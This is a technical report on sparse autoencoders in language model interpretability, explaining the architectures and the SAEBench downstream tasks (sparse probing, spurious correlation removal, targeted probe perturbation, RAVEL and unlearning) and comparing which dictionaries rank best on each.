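# Do downstream tasks agree on which sparse dictionaries are best?

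## Sparse dictionaries and why they are ranked by tasks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a person can understand, and they train SAEs mostly on language models. They also call an SAE a dictionary, after its set of directions.

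At each layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Its individual entries are rarely easy to interpret, since most of them respond to a range of unrelated things. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. On this view, a model whose activations have *n* entries encodes far more than *n* concepts, each as a direction in the space of activations. The concepts seldom interfere with each other because only a few are present on any one input. If this is right, we can interpret an activation by finding the directions and seeing which few are present. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) were among the first to attempt this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find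 Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their method needs only unlabelled activations, so nobody has to specify in advance which concepts to look for.

In this report, a *feature* is a direction or concept that the language model uses, and a *latent* is a unit of the dictionary, which may or may not match a feature. Much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

### Encoder, latents and decoder

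A dictionary has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of latent values *f*(*x*), nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The activation function σ sets most latents to zero. Each latent has an encoder rule, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction (one column of $W_{dec}$), which it scales by its activation and adds to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the dictionary's width.

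In a two-dimensional example, the activation is *x* = (3.2, 4.1) and the dictionary has width four, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The encoder uses the same directions and no offsets, so the latents are 3.2, 4.1, 5.2 and 0.1 before σ acts. If σ keeps only the largest value and zeroes the rest, the decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The squared error is 0.01, while the activation's squared length is about 27. If all four latents stayed on, the decoder would return (6.4, 8.2), twice the true activation, because the directions overlap and the sum includes the same content more than once.

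One latent is active on this token. If three were active on the next token, the average over the two would be 2. A dictionary's L0 is this average taken over a large body of text, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

In the original recipe, training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent values. It replaces a count of active latents, because a count provides no gradient for training. The coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training gives up for sparsity. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) notes that, for a given training method and width, it is typically impossible to increase sparsity without losing fidelity.

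### Seven architectures

Most of the designs that researchers now compare are attempts to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. The starting point is the *ReLU* SAE, whose activation function replaces negative values with zero and whose L1 penalty supplies the rest of the sparsity. The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a single latent that could reconstruct the value 1 perfectly. With λ = 1 the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1/2, so the reconstruction is half the correct size. Their *Gated* SAE separates detecting which latents are active from estimating their strength, and applies the penalty only to the detection.

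*Jumping Ahead* introduced the *JumpReLU* SAE, which has a separate learned threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Training directly penalises the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because this count has no useful gradient of its own.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their *TopK* SAE keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and zeroes the others (the worked example above used *k* = 1), so choosing *k* sets L0 directly. But every token then gets the same number of latents, however much information it carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore applied the limit to a whole batch, keeping the *n* × *k* largest values across all *n* tokens. In their trials, some tokens had a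 single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

*P-anneal* keeps the ReLU encoder but changes the sparsity penalty during training. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) proposed the method. The penalty is the sum of the latent values, each raised to a power *p*, which is lowered from 1 to 0.2 by the end of training. As *p* approaches zero, each active latent contributes close to 1 whatever its size, so the penalty approximates the number of active latents, which is what researchers wanted to penalize originally.

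These six designs differ in how they limit which latents are active. The *Matryoshka* SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents, using the BatchTopK rule to decide which ones fire. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the five errors. Early latents contribute to every reconstruction, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves narrow ones to later latents.

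### Splitting and absorption

The nesting addresses two faults that grow worse in wide dictionaries. One is *feature splitting*, in which several specialised latents replace a general one. A narrow dictionary may have a latent for punctuation marks, while a wider one may have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and co-workers that when the width doubles, only about a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts that the smaller dictionary already had, but more sparsely.

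In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found an example in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" because a latent specific to that name fired instead.

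Training for sparsity encourages absorption. "Lily" implies "female", so a dictionary with an intact female-words latent activates two latents on the token "Lily". If the decoder direction of the Lily latent already contains the female component, the dictionary can produce the same reconstruction with only the Lily latent active, which lowers the training loss. A researcher who uses the female-words latent to detect gender, or switches it off to remove gender, will then miss Lily, and the reconstruction error will not show the problem.

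### Why nobody can read quality off directly

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the field's standard tests, defines SAE quality as how closely the latents' directions align with semantically meaningful features. Measuring that directly would require a list of the features a language model uses, which nobody has.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues looked for a setting where part of such a list exists. They trained dictionaries on models that predict moves in chess and Othello. Properties of a board, such as a knight being on F3, can be stated exactly, so one can measure how well the dictionary's best latent detects each property. English prose has no equivalent of the board to check latents against. Even for the games, the researchers chose which properties to include, and they concede that their scores are sensitive to their preconceptions about what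 a model should represent.

Researchers can always compute how well a dictionary reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, and for some years they used this measure to justify most new architectures. Gao and colleagues point out that it breaks down at the extreme. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token and decoder directions packed densely through the whole space would reconstruct every activation perfectly at the lowest possible L0, yet reveal nothing about the model's structure.

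Nobody trains such a dictionary, so the argument shows only that the measure can fail in principle. The Matryoshka comparison shows it failing at ordinary settings. With 40 active latents per token on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, the BatchTopK dictionary explained 72% of the variance in the activations and the Matryoshka dictionary 70%. But on a test of absorption that uses the first letters of words, where a lower rate is better, the BatchTopK dictionary had a rate of 0.49 and the Matryoshka dictionary 0.05.

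Fidelity can be measured by comparing the activation with its reconstruction, or by putting the reconstruction back into the language model and measuring how much its next-token predictions worsen. These measures can rank dictionaries differently. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but JumpReLU worsened the predictions less at two of the three. How large the damage appears also depends on the scale used. Gao and colleagues substituted the output of a dictionary with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The dictionary scored 98.2% on the customary scale, where 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is the loss of the untouched model, but GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

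Experimenters can check recovery directly on synthetic data, because they define the true features themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports one such experiment with 128 features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with *k* = 20 but only 23.4% with *k* = 50, even though the larger *k* gives the decoder more latents to reconstruct with. The survey rightly warns against reading this as a ranking for real language models, whose activations may not resemble the synthetic ones. Still, the result supports treating recovery and reconstruction as separate outcomes.

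Researchers who cannot check a dictionary against the true features can instead score it on downstream tasks that good latents should make easy. Gao and colleagues tested whether any single latent tracked the label in each of 61 yes-or-no datasets. In December 2024 a beta version of SAEBench, a suite of such tests, was released, and in the accompanying post Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". In the full paper, *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) are more guarded. They treat the curve of reconstruction against sparsity as necessary but not sufficient and add other measures, for eight in all. The additions include detecting labelled concepts from a handful of latents, removing a gender cue from a classifier, and suppressing a model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

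### The common pool of dictionaries

Ranking requires dictionaries that differ in known ways and are otherwise alike. SAEBench provides over 200 of them, and most comparisons between tasks use these or others built in the same way.

| Property | Values in the SAEBench pool |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal, Matryoshka (with the BatchTopK rule) |
| Width | 4k, 16k and 65k latents |
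| Target L0 | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 |
| Language model and layer | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 |
| Training data | 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public text corpus, in the same order for every dictionary |

Seven architectures, three widths and six target sparsities give 126 combinations for each of the two language models. The activations come from a layer near the middle of each model, and are taken from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The pool also includes snapshots of some TopK and ReLU dictionaries from earlier in training.

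The dictionaries are well matched, but not perfectly. Only the TopK family lets the trainer fix L0 in advance. The other architectures require tuning a penalty to reach the target L0 and may miss it, so a JumpReLU and a TopK dictionary with the same nominal L0 can differ in their actual L0. Every dictionary was trained on the same number of tokens regardless of width, so the widest had no extra data to train their additional latents. The training recipe can also affect results considerably. In the beta release, the ReLU dictionaries seemed relatively free of absorption. After the team improved the recipe for the 2025 release, they showed the most absorption, and the team now believes the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents (units that never fire).

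A shared pool makes it possible to rank the same dictionaries on each task and compare the rankings. Researchers disagree about whether the tasks measure the same quality. Chanin treats six of the SAEBench measures as proxies for overall quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues hold that the suite captures different aspects of performance, which can't be meaningfully combined into a single score. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise distinguish the recovery of features, their interpretability, their faithfulness to the model's own computation and their usefulness for a task, and observe that nothing in the definitions requires the four to agree. Comparing the rankings can test these views. If two tasks measure the same quality, a dictionary that beats another on one task should usually beat it on the other, and the rankings should differ only where noise reorders dictionaries with nearly equal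 scores.

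## How each task turns a dictionary into a score

Each of the five tasks starts from material with known answers, such as biographies labelled by profession or questions about the country a city is in. An evaluator picks out the latents that seem to go with a concept, reads or changes their values, and measures the result. Karvonen and colleagues assembled the tasks in SAEBench from separately developed methods, most of them published in 2024. Some of those methods originally had another purpose, and the SAEBench versions differ from the originals in ways that affect the score.

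Typical scores also differ a lot between tasks. Chanin ran four of the five tasks on a JumpReLU SAE with 65k latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. The averages over five runs give a rough idea of the typical score on each of those tasks.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry a particular piece of information. A sparse probe may use only *k* of those activations. Gurnee and co-workers applied sparse probes to individual neurons in 2023, and Gao and colleagues adapted the idea to dictionaries a year later. If a probe that uses a single latent can distinguish French text from other text, the dictionary has a latent that tracks French.

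SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind, drawn from five datasets. They cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in the Europarl corpus, programming languages in GitHub files, and topics in AG News articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. For each one, the evaluation goes through four steps:

1. Encode the activation at every token and average each latent's value over the text.
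2. For each latent, take its mean over the positive texts and its mean over the negative texts, and keep the *k* latents for which the two means differ most.
3. Train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those *k* values into a probability, to predict the label.
4. Record its accuracy on the test texts.

Suppose one latent averages 0.9 on French texts and 0 on the others, while a second averages 2.0 on French texts and 1.4 on the others. The differences are 0.9 and 0.6, so with *k* = 1 the probe uses the first latent. If the second latent's activations were all twice as large, its difference would be 1.2 and the probe would use it instead, even though it would separate the languages no better. Karvonen and colleagues chose this rule because Gurnee's group had found that it works about as well as more complex ones, and it is much simpler.

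With one latent, the logistic regression does little more than set a cut-off. The cut-off can be anywhere, so a latent that fires weakly on unrelated text isn't penalized as long as it fires more strongly on the right text. The procedure doesn't use the decoder. SAEBench reports results for *k* = 1, 2 and 5, with *k* = 1 as the main setting. The Gemma Scope dictionary scores 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five. A probe that reads raw entries of the activation vector instead of latents reaches 0.65 on the same layer, so the useful range of scores is fairly narrow.

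SAEBench later added a second version of the test, called sae-probes, which comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). To find out whether dictionaries help with probing, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes on latents with ordinary probes on the whole activation, and the latents gave no consistent advantage. SAEBench uses the same method to compare dictionaries with each other.

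The collection has 113 binary tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as spotting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, to hard ones, such as guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. The older test has 35 tasks across five datasets, and Chanin compares the 113 tasks with the five datasets. The two versions are not fully independent, because Kantamneni and colleagues took seven of their tasks from an early release of SAEBench.

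Their rule for choosing latents uses the same difference of means. It keeps the *k* latents with the largest $|\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}|$, where $\bar{f}_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar{f}_i^{\,-}$ are latent *i*'s mean values on the positive and negative training texts. But the rule uses only the latent's value on each text's last token, whereas SAEBench's own test averages over all tokens. A latent that fires only once, in the middle of a long text, therefore has a small positive value in SAEBench's test but a value of zero here.

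The other change is in the classifier. Sae-probes adds an L1 penalty on the size of the probe's weights and tries ten penalty strengths, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. It keeps the strength that does best on validation data (examples held back from training). With 13 to 128 examples, Kantamneni and colleagues use cross-validation, splitting the data into six parts and holding back each in turn. With more than 128, they hold back a single fifth of the data. Most of their experiments follow this second rule, because they used 1,024 training examples where the dataset had that many.

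The older test scores probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The SAEBench version also reports accuracy. For the Gemma Scope dictionary, accuracy rises from 0.763 with one latent to 0.800 with five, a much smaller gain than in the older test.

### Spurious correlation removal

Probing tests whether a latent correlates with a concept, while spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents removes the concept. SCR is based on SHIFT, a method that uses a dictionary to repair classifiers, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In SHIFT, a person looks at the latents that a classifier depends on, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and switches those off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept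 Erasure Tasks*, automated the person's part and used the success of the repair to score the dictionary.

The repair needs a classifier with a known fault. In one of SAEBench's eight setups, the evaluator trains a linear classifier to separate professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Either profession or gender is enough to separate the two groups, and the classifier learns to use some of both. The evaluator then tests it on a balanced set with all four combinations of profession and gender. A classifier that used only gender would get half of these right.

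To find the latents for gender, the evaluator trains another probe, this time to predict gender itself. Let *P* be the weights of this probe and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent *i*. When the latent has the value $f_i$, it adds $f_i\,(d_i \cdot P)$ to the probe's output. Its attribution score is the average difference in this contribution between the two groups of texts:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot P)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-})$$

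Here $\bar{f}_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar{f}_i^{\,-}$ are the latent's mean values on biographies of women and of men. For example, a latent for the word "she" with $d_i \cdot P = 0.5$ that averages 4 on women's biographies and 0 on men's would score 2. A latent for full stops with the same $d_i \cdot P$ that averages 6.0 and 5.9 would score only 0.05. To score highly, a latent therefore needs both a relevant direction and a different level of activity in the two groups, whereas sparse probing selects latents by activity alone. SCR takes the *N* latents with the largest absolute scores.

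The evaluator sets these latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues add the dictionary's original reconstruction error back after the edit, and most of the terms then cancel. If *L* is the set of chosen latents, the biased classifier receives

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Setting the chosen latents to zero leaves the original activation minus their contribution. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the activation was (3.2, 4.1) and the only active latent contributed (3.12, 4.16). Setting that latent to zero leaves (0.08, −0.06), the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Poor reconstruction therefore doesn't directly lower a dictionary's SCR score, as long as the chosen latents remove the right content.

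The score is the share of the possible repair that the edit achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

All three accuracies are for predicting profession on the balanced set. $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the edit, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the edit, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier gets 0.60, the unbiased one gets 0.90, and the edit raises the biased one to 0.75, then SCR is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. If the edit also removes the information the classifier used to predict profession, and accuracy falls to 0.54, SCR is −0.2.

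The division puts pairs of different difficulty on one scale, but it also magnifies small changes in accuracy where the bias did little harm. With the accuracies above, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy raises SCR by about 0.03. If the biased classifier had started at 0.85, the same gain would raise SCR by 0.2.

Four of the eight setups use pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal. The other four use pairs of Amazon product categories, such as software and electronics, with review sentiment as the unwanted signal.

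Two SCR values are comparable only at the same *N*. The Gemma Scope dictionary, for example, scores 0.174 at *N* = 10, 0.263 at 20 and 0.351 at 500. SAEBench tests values from 5 to 500 and presents its main results at 20, which Karvonen and colleagues consider practical for a person to inspect. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

The 2024 version of SHIFT could filter latents using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated from 0 to 4 how closely each one related to gender or to profession. Its agreement with human labels was moderate (Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession). SAEBench omits this filter to avoid the cost and possible biases of the judge. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81, but without it the score no longer directly measures whether a person could have recognised the chosen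 latents as being about gender.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels per text, one of which can serve as the unwanted signal, and few datasets have that. In the same 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues therefore introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five categories of Amazon products.

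For each class, the evaluator trains a probe to separate its texts from a mixture of the others. The evaluator then ranks the latents by the attribution formula from SCR, but keeps the sign and selects only latents that push the probe toward the class. It sets the top *N* latents for one class to zero and tests all the probes again. If the dictionary represents the concepts with separate latents, deleting the dentist latents should greatly reduce the dentist probe's accuracy without changing the accountant probe's.

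Write $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe *j* before any edit and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after the edit that targets class *i*. Then

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

This is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others. The SAEBench paper prints both differences in reverse order, which would give good dictionaries negative scores. Its charts and Chanin's description use the order shown here.

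With three classes, and probes that all start at 0.95, the accuracies after each edit might look like this:

| Latents set to zero | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Dentist | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Filmmaker | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The drops on the diagonal are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.25. The six other drops add up to 0.09, so their mean is 0.015. TPP is 0.25 − 0.015 = 0.235. The 2024 formula used maxima instead of the two means, so a single class could decide the result.

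Unlike SCR, TPP has no reference classifier that defines a perfect score. If half the test texts belong to the class, a probe that can no longer detect the class will still be right half the time. A probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can then lose about 0.45, so TPP cannot go much higher than that. It is often far lower, because removing ten latents may barely affect a probe that relies on many. The Gemma Scope dictionary scores 0.025 at *N* = 10 and 0.345 at *N* = 500.

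Karvonen and colleagues say they set latents to zero in both tests because this removes a concept only if the evaluator has found nearly all the latents that carry it. Pushing a few latents hard can change what a model does even if many others also carry the concept. The two remaining tasks use these more forceful kinds of intervention, and they score the language model's own answers, whereas SCR and TPP score probes.

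### RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), a dataset for testing whether an interpretability method can separate the attributes of one entity. Paris, for example, has attributes such as a country, a continent and a language, and a model must encode all of them somewhere in its activations for the word. A method that separates them can change the continent without changing the language.

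The new value comes from another entity. The evaluator runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and, separately, on a sentence about Tokyo such as "Tokyo is a large city". The evaluator then replaces some of Paris's latent values with Tokyo's and has the model finish the sentence about Paris, which it should now complete with "Asia". The evaluator makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French".

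In symbols, let *m* be a mask with a 1 for each latent to be replaced and a 0 for each latent to be kept. The edited latents are

$$f' = (1 - m) \odot f(\text{Paris}) + m \odot f(\text{Tokyo})$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder turns *f*′ into an activation, which takes the place of the original one at the last token of the entity's name.

SAEBench departs most from its source in how it chooses *m*. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents, then replaced the latents with large enough weights. SAEBench learns the mask directly. It starts with values between 0 and 1 and adjusts them on 7,000 examples, half used to train the mask to change the target attribute and half to train it to leave the other attributes alone. During training, the values become a yes-or-no choice for each latent. SAEBench therefore selects latents by optimising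 the same two things it then measures on 3,000 separate examples. None of the other four tasks tunes its choice of individual latents to the final score in this way.

The *cause* score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new entity's value. The *isolation* score is the share in which another attribute keeps its old value. Their average is the *disentangle* score:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

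The Gemma Scope dictionary has a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, which average to 0.706. (Chanin's appendix uses the names differently, with "disentangle" for the preservation of other attributes and "isolation" for the combination, but the figures in the same paper fit the definition given here.)

A mask that replaces nothing would change no attribute, so its cause score would be near 0 and its isolation score near 1. A mask that replaces everything would ideally have a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0. If the dictionary reconstructs activations well, both masks average about 0.5, so an average's distance from 0.5 is more informative than its distance from zero.

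At the upper end, Karvonen and colleagues provide a supervised reference score of 0.87. It comes from a method that uses the labelled examples to learn a mask and its own directions in the activation space, rather than taking directions from a dictionary. They trained this method for ten passes over the data, compared with two for the dictionaries' masks, because it has more parameters to fit.

Even this method doesn't reach a score of 1, and perhaps none could. Huang and colleagues warn that a model may not store two attributes separately. For example, a city's country determines its continent, yet the test counts an error if changing Paris's country to Japan also changes its continent to Asia.

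SAEBench uses two of the five entity types in the original dataset. It edits country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 sentence templates on which the model's unedited answers are most accurate, because a failed edit is not very informative if the model's answer was already wrong.

This task also treats reconstruction error differently from SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues left the error out because they found that adding it back often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. The model therefore computes its answer from the dictionary's version of the activation, which lacks whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

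### Unlearning

The last task tests whether suppressing latents can make a model fail questions on a dangerous subject while it still answers questions on other subjects. It follows *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which used WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology.

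The evaluator selects latents by how often they fire and ignores how strongly. It measures the share of tokens on which each latent is active in a *forget set* of texts from the hazardous field and in a *retain set* of ordinary Wikipedia text. It discards latents that fire too often on the retain set, then selects the remaining latents that fire most often on the forget set. For example, if the limit on the retain set is 0.01 (1%), a latent active on 8% of forget tokens and 2% of retain tokens is discarded, while one active on 3% and 0.1% remains a candidate.

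The intervention replaces a chosen latent's value with a fixed negative number, −*c*, whenever the latent fires, and does nothing otherwise. This is a conditional form of steering. Steering in general means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the output toward or away from a concept.

Farrell and colleagues showed why the latent has to be set to a negative value, using a single question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The latent responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. Its confidence began to fall when they set the latent to between −10 and −15, and at around −20 it gave a wrong answer with equally high confidence. The latent's highest natural activation on the hazardous texts was about 11, so the negative value had to be at least as large in magnitude as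 the latent's natural maximum.

Such a push might remove knowledge, or it might only disrupt the model whenever the subject comes up. Farrell and colleagues tested this by using the original latents to determine when to intervene, but pushing along the decoder directions of random latents. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of the model, unlearning became much weaker, which suggests that the directions matter. On the older Gemma-2B-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones, so for that model and dictionary, at least, the latents may have served mainly to detect biology.

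To measure forgetting, we need questions the model knew the answers to, but guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Farrell and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. The older model got 44% of WMDP-bio right under ordinary scoring, but only 172 of the 1,273 questions (13.5%) passed this filter. They applied the same filter to questions on US history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Accuracy on these shows how much unrelated knowledge the model keeps.

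SAEBench turns the two accuracies into one number by trying several settings for every dictionary. It uses two limits for the retain set (0.001 and 0.01), two numbers of latents (10 and 20) and four values of *c* (25, 50, 100 and 200), which makes 16 combinations. It discards every combination that does not keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99 and takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest. Three of the combinations might give these results:

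| Setting | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 latents, *c* = 25 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Allowed |
| 10 latents, *c* = 50 | 0.80 | 0.995 | Allowed, and the lowest |
| 20 latents, *c* = 100 | 0.55 | 0.97 | Discarded |

The dictionary scores 0.80. In SAEBench, more forgetting gives a better score, and dictionaries that remove nothing score near zero.

The cut-off is strict. The filter keeps only questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so the model starts with an accuracy of 1. Farrell and colleagues had 300 such MMLU questions for Gemma-2-2B-it, so three wrong answers would rule a setting out. The third setting in the table removes far more knowledge than the second but contributes nothing to the score. The same questions are also used both to pick the best setting and to grade it, which somewhat inflates every dictionary's score.

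Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the available tests for its unlearning to be measured, so the score covers a single subject. Chanin left the task out of the audit because it requires chat models, while the other measures use base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

### The five procedures side by side

| Task | How it selects latents | What it does to them | What it scores | Datasets |
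|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Largest difference in mean activation between positive and negative texts; *k* = 1, 2 or 5 | Reads their values | Accuracy of a logistic regression on the *k* latents | 35 tasks from Bias in Bios, Amazon Reviews, Europarl, GitHub and AG News; 113 tasks in sae-probes |
| SCR | Largest absolute attribution to a probe for the unwanted concept; 5 to 500 latents | Sets them to zero | Share of a biased classifier's lost accuracy that returns | Four pairs of professions from Bias in Bios and four pairs of products from Amazon Reviews |
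| TPP | Largest positive attribution to the probe for one class; 5 to 500 latents | Sets them to zero | Drop in accuracy of that class's probe minus the mean drop of the others | Five professions from Bias in Bios and five product categories from Amazon Reviews |
| RAVEL | Mask learned from 7,000 examples | Replaces their values with those of another entity | Average of the cause and isolation scores, from the model's answers | Cities and Nobel laureates, three attributes each |
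| Unlearning | Rarely active on the retain set, most often active on the forget set; 10 or 20 latents | Sets them to a negative value whenever they fire | Lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99 | WMDP-bio and four MMLU subjects; WikiText as the retain set |

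## Which dictionaries win on which task

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka dictionaries score best on five of SAEBench's eight measures, but their lead depends on sparsity, width and the language model. Karvonen and colleagues mostly compare dictionaries with 65k latents, because the architectures differ most at that width. For those dictionaries, the table shows which architecture leads at L0 between 40 and 200, and which part of the full L0 range tends to have the highest scores.

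| Measure | Leader at L0 40 to 200 | L0 with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | BatchTopK below 100, little difference above | High |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | High |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Usually 20 to 200 |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Above 400 |
| One-latent probing | Matryoshka, or close to it | Moderate, but above 200 for ReLU |

The other two measures are unlearning and automated interpretability. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent, then uses the description to predict which texts make the latent fire. This test has often failed to distinguish between architectures.

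### Architecture

Matryoshka dictionaries lead most clearly on absorption and SCR, where Karvonen and colleagues put the margin at 30–40%. Scoring noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Chanin scored one dictionary repeatedly with different random seeds and estimated that two single-run SCR scores at *N* = 10 must differ by 0.031 before we can rule out seed noise with 95% confidence. A 30% lead over that dictionary's average score of 0.174 would be about 0.05.

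Luck in training is harder to rule out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 dictionaries in the pool, one for each combination of settings. Only three of the target sparsities (40, 80 and 160) lie between 40 and 200. At 65k latents on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka lead therefore comes from comparing three Matryoshka dictionaries with 18 others, each trained once.

Matryoshka's lead also depends on which measures one trusts. Chanin's audit recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate dictionaries. Without them, Matryoshka still leads on absorption and RAVEL, and perhaps on probing. The absorption result is the least surprising, since absorption is one of the faults nested training was meant to fix. The SAEBench paper names Matryoshka the winner on probing, but Karvonen and colleagues call it only "near best" in their March 2025 post.

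*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which compares dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features, provides some separate support for the probing result. Of five architectures, Matryoshka had the best probing scores and its decoder directions matched the true features most closely, even though it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, whose encoder picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed best but did poorly on both other measures. The Matryoshka scores dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents had died.

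In SAEBench, the architectures rank differently on reconstruction. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK is best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most architectures are about equal, with P-anneal and ReLU still behind. Architectures that reconstruct better don't reliably do better on other metrics. For example, Gated reconstructs better than P-anneal, but P-anneal consistently has less absorption.

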